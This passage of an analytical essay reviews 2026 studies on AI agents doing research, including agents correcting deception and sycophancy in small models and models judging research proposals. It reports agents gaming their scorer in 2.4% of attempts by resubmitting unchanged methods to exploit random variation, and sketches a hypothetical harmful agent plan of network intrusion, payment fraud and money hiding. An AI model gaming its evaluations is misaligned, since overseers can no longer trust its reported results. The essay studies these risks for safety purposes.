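Automated research allows a more direct comparison of tasks with and without a measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score from several public tests. The agents could see each other's results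 and build on them.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, and gave each up to eight hours. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

This doesn't show that a typical proposal from the agents was better than a typical human one. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods per fault, while the researchers had only about four ideas per fault and couldn't revise them after seeing a score. If every proposal had been equally likely to be the best, the agents would have won on a given fault about 97% of the time, and on all seven about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that picking the highest of many noisy scores favours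 the agents.

The agents still needed good proposals. Nearly all their methods for a given fault followed one approach from the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues took away the agents' survey of the literature, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 29.4%. When the agents could no longer read each other's results, the share fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. These were single runs, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little, but they suggest that prior knowledge and feedback from the verifier both contributed, whereas the dilemma treats them as alternatives.

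The quality of the verifier mattered too. Agents that optimised for only one test found nothing that generalised. The best methods, however, also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation.

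*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated the proposer's contribution. The model being tested could only suggest experiments and interpret the results. A separate agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, including the limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. Since everyone had the same programmer, scoring and budget, differences in the results must come mainly from the choice of experiments.

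The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So on these tasks, the model was not making up for poor proposals by running more experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose eight problems that were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and they specified them in advance.

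### Research without a score

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well language models propose research ideas when no score is available. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models covered the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the published papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so most of them were probably not good ideas that people had missed.

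In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions.

Without an external verifier, a system might ask a language model to judge the proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models can do this, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had a clear preference. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Each model's score had a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and almost all the scores were too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

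When a judge chooses between one good and one bad proposal, it adds about 0.25 bits of selection if it is right 60% of the time, 0.6 bits if it is right 77% of the time, and 1 bit if it is always right. A language model judge is therefore a poor substitute for a verifier on this kind of task.

*TASTE* tests how well models judge proposals, so its result doesn't show that they write poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals in the test. The test measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which projects would succeed. The researchers were also allowed to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. When Baig and colleagues looked only at pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

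These studies partly support the sceptic. An agent attempting something that nobody had done before and that it couldn't rehearse would have to choose good directions without a score, and current models seem weakest at this. But people keep turning unmeasured tasks into measured ones. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous frmsaul (2026) recommends doing this for AI safety, but notes that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving. Someone with harmful aims could do the same for another task.

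When a task lacks a good verifier, it is harder for an agent to carry out a harmful plan by trial and error, but the agent's mistakes can also be dangerous because people have more trouble catching them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI agents that do safety research on their successors. Much of this work is hard to check, so the results could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it was not. This could happen even if no agent was trying to cause harm.

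### When a model knows only some domains

The evidence suggests that language models know some things about the world but can't predict everything. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, while other recent models judged research proposals poorly. A model may have an accurate world model of one domain, only world knowledge about another, and neither for a third.

A long plan usually involves several domains. Suppose an agent has to break into a network, persuade an employee to approve a payment, and keep investigators from tracing the money. If its chances of success at these steps are 99%, 50% and 5%, the whole plan succeeds about 2.5% of the time. Improving the first step to 100% would make almost no difference. An overall benchmark score can't reveal this, because it doesn't show which steps the agent would fail or whether it could retry them.

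In this example, the sceptic is right that the agent is unlikely to succeed by itself, but that is because it is weak at one step. A person who knows how to hide money could take over that step and, if he never failed at it, raise the chance of success to about 50%. Gaps in a model's knowledge therefore protect less against people who use the model to cause harm than against an agent acting alone. They also protect only until developers fill them, which is easiest where proposals take little effort to test.
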